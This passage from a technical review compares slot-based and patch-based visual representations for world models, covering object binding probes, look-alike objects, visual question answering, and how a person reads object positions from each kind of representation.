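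A feature map of this kind responds to an appearance, so two red circles activate the same map. Collu, Majellaro and colleagues (2024), in *Slot Structured World Models*, show an example in which both circles end up together in two of C-SWM's object vectors. Their own model, SSWM, gets its slots from a pretrained Slot Attention encoder instead. They compared the models in a flat world where an agent pushes shapes that may look alike. The scores are the percentage of predictions that ranked the true outcome first:

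| | C-SWM, 1 step | SSWM, 1 step | C-SWM, 10 steps | SSWM, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent moves | 72.0 | 98.2 | 23.7 | 88.0 |
| Agent pushes one object | 89.7 | 97.5 | 20.3 | 73.8 |
| Agent pushes several | 86.3 | 97.2 | 19.3 | 68.3 |

This suggests that Saanum and colleagues compared CWM with a fairly weak slot model. The weakness matters less for their grid cubes and flat shapes, which differ in color, than for scenes with objects that look alike. They did include Slot Attention in a test of image reconstruction, where it did slightly better than the models without slots.

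The ranking score is a bigger problem for both studies. When Collu and colleagues gave C-SWM two feature maps per object instead of four, it scored 100% at every horizon in all three tests, although its maps still failed to isolate the objects. SSWM scored almost as well with slots from DISA, the model that separates shape from texture, but some of SSWM's decoded predictions were badly wrong.

A model that encodes the red ball but not the blue one can still rank the right frame first, as long as no other test sequence ends with the red ball in the same place. Each model also ranks the frames in its own vector space, so two models can get the same percentage while encoding different amounts of information. A fairer comparison would read every object's position from both models' predictions and report the errors in centimeters.

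### Patches that belong together

A world model can also keep a vector for each image patch instead of using slots, as DINO-WM does with DINOv2 features. An object such as a red ball is then spread over several patches, and reading its properties requires knowing which ones.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, found that the patch vectors themselves contain much of this information. For two patches x and y, their probe computes

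P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The matrix W, which the probe learns from labeled objects, weights the products of the numbers in x with those in y. On DINOv2-Large, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". CLIP, which learns from captions, reached 82.9%. MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, reached only 76.3%, so the ability depends on how a model was trained.

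Li and colleagues also took the part of each patch's vector that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of the same image. The accuracy of networks newly trained to outline individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2% (mean overlap), which suggests that this part carries information such networks need.

Two patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can use distance as a cue. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer depends on distance. With DINOv3 on COCO photographs, the probability it gave that two patches of the same object belonged together fell from 0.69 for neighbors to 0.44 for patches more than 15 patches apart. A robot arm may extend beyond that distance, though a small ball would be well within it. On another set of photographs, the probe correctly joined 97.5% of pairs on the smallest objects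 and 61.6% on the largest. It was also 12 to 13 points worse at telling apart two objects of the same class than two of different classes.

*I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) reports that such probes also do better when an object's contour is continuous, even with distance and surface similarity controlled. Singal found practically no effect of partial occlusion between objects of equal size, though the contour result might suggest one.

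Objects that look alike, such as two identical balls, are the hardest case. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) isolates this case by comparing, for example, two patches of one zebra with one patch from each of two zebras. Both pairs have the same distance and direction between their patches. The score is the chance that the pair from one animal has the higher similarity, so 0.5 is guessing. Plain similarity of patch vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight pretrained models. This shows that the information is hard to see in the vectors, but it may still be there, because the test trained no probe.

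Selected attention heads did better, at 0.62 to 0.81. In these heads, all patches of one zebra tend to draw information from the same region of the image, while those of an identical copy draw from another. Grouping DINOv2's patches by the region they draw from gave an FG-ARI of 0.615 on scenes with repeated objects, compared with 0.356 for the slot model SPOT. A model without slots can separate look-alike objects better than one with slots. However, FG-ARI ignores the background, so the score doesn't reflect that this grouping broke the background into fragments.

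Finding an object's patches isn't enough to determine its properties. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish between knowing which patches belong together and knowing which features belong together, for example that the circle is blue. They note that models built on vision transformers often assign features to the wrong object.

### Slots against patch features in question answering

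Questions about images test whether another network can use the objects' properties. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 kinds of representation. On textured synthetic scenes, a two-layer Transformer answered better from DINOSAURv2's slots than from the DINOv2 patches those slots summarize. With five layers, it answered almost as well from the patches as from the slots. The patches evidently contained the information, but in a form that took more computation to extract.

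The single vector of a VAE did far worse. A 20-layer Transformer reading it, with eight times as many images and five times as much training, still couldn't match a two-layer Transformer reading Slot Attention's slots. This doesn't show that world models without slots would do as badly, because the VAE learned only to reconstruct still images, and Saanum and colleagues found that prediction separates objects best.

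Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, asked about objects whose combination of shape, size and material never occurred in training. The harder the setting, the fewer combinations the models had seen. On the textured scenes, the accuracies in percent were:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, 2 layers | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
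| Slots, 2 layers | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| Patches, 5 layers | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Slots, 5 layers | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Slots helped most when the network reading them was small. On the two other datasets the differences were much smaller, and patches usually did slightly better when the reading network had five layers. Some of the slots' advantage may come from familiarity with the images, since Kapl and colleagues trained the slot models on each dataset but used DINOv2 without further training.

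Patches do better than slots when large language models read the features. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected slots and patches to several language models and found that patches scored higher on nearly every test. The gap was widest when the model had to locate an object from a description. With the language model Vicuna, DINOv2's patches scored 67.4% and the best slots 45.1%. Singh and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from a similar setup. When their smaller language model had to detect whether an object was present, seven slots did as well as 196 patches (82.1% and 82.0%). Detecting an object requires less detail than locating it, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

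Dey and colleagues also report that linear probes read category and position better from patches than from slots, but the setup gives patches an advantage. The researchers chose the patches using the true outlines of the six largest objects, so the probe never had to find an object. For position, the probe had to predict the center of the patch rather than the center of the object, and a patch vector almost inevitably encodes the patch's location in the image.

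A second comparison is fairer. It takes a slot's own mask and averages the DINOv2 features inside it, so both readouts depend on the same division of the image:

| Seven slots | Category, % | Horizontal position, R² | Vertical position, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR, slot | 49.1 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, average in mask | 61.2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DINOSAURv2, slot | 62.8 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| DINOSAURv2, average in mask | 62.8 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

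Dey and colleagues conclude that encoding features into slots loses information. This holds for FT-DINOSAUR's categories but not for DINOSAURv2, where readouts from slots and from averaged patch features are practically identical. The averaging still needed the slot model's masks, so a sensible compromise may be to use slots to find the object and patch features to read its properties.

### What a person has to supply

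To read the red ball's position from a single scene vector, a person needs labeled examples and a fixed list of objects, because the probe has separate outputs for each object, such as one for the red ball's horizontal position. On a real table, someone has to measure the positions used as labels. Linear probes read the pusher and the block well from LeWM's single vector, but PushT always contains the same two objects. If someone adds a green ball to the table, the old probe has no output for it, whereas a shared slot probe can at least be applied to the new ball's slot. With two identical balls, the person also needs a rule for which output describes which ball. If the rule is left to right, each output switches to the other ball whenever the balls pass each other.

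A slot decoder like the one for the grid cubes would need only images, not position labels, and a person could find the red ball by looking at the separate pictures. But it would reintroduce slots and their failures, and Saanum and colleagues ran it only on encoded frames, not predicted ones.

With patch features, the person has to identify which patches belong to the ball. In the present frame, they can click on the ball and let a same-object probe find its other patches. That probe must first learn from outlined objects, though not necessarily from this table. The center of the collected patches gives the ball's position in the image, while reading its color and shape requires a property probe applied to the patches' average features.

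A predicted frame has no image to click on, so the person would have to start from the ball's patches in the last real frame and look for the most similar ones in each predicted frame. If two identical balls come close together, this search can switch from one to the other, just as a slot can. Singal's results suggest that a same-object probe would be least reliable in this situation. Neither Singal nor Li and colleagues tested their probes on predicted patches.
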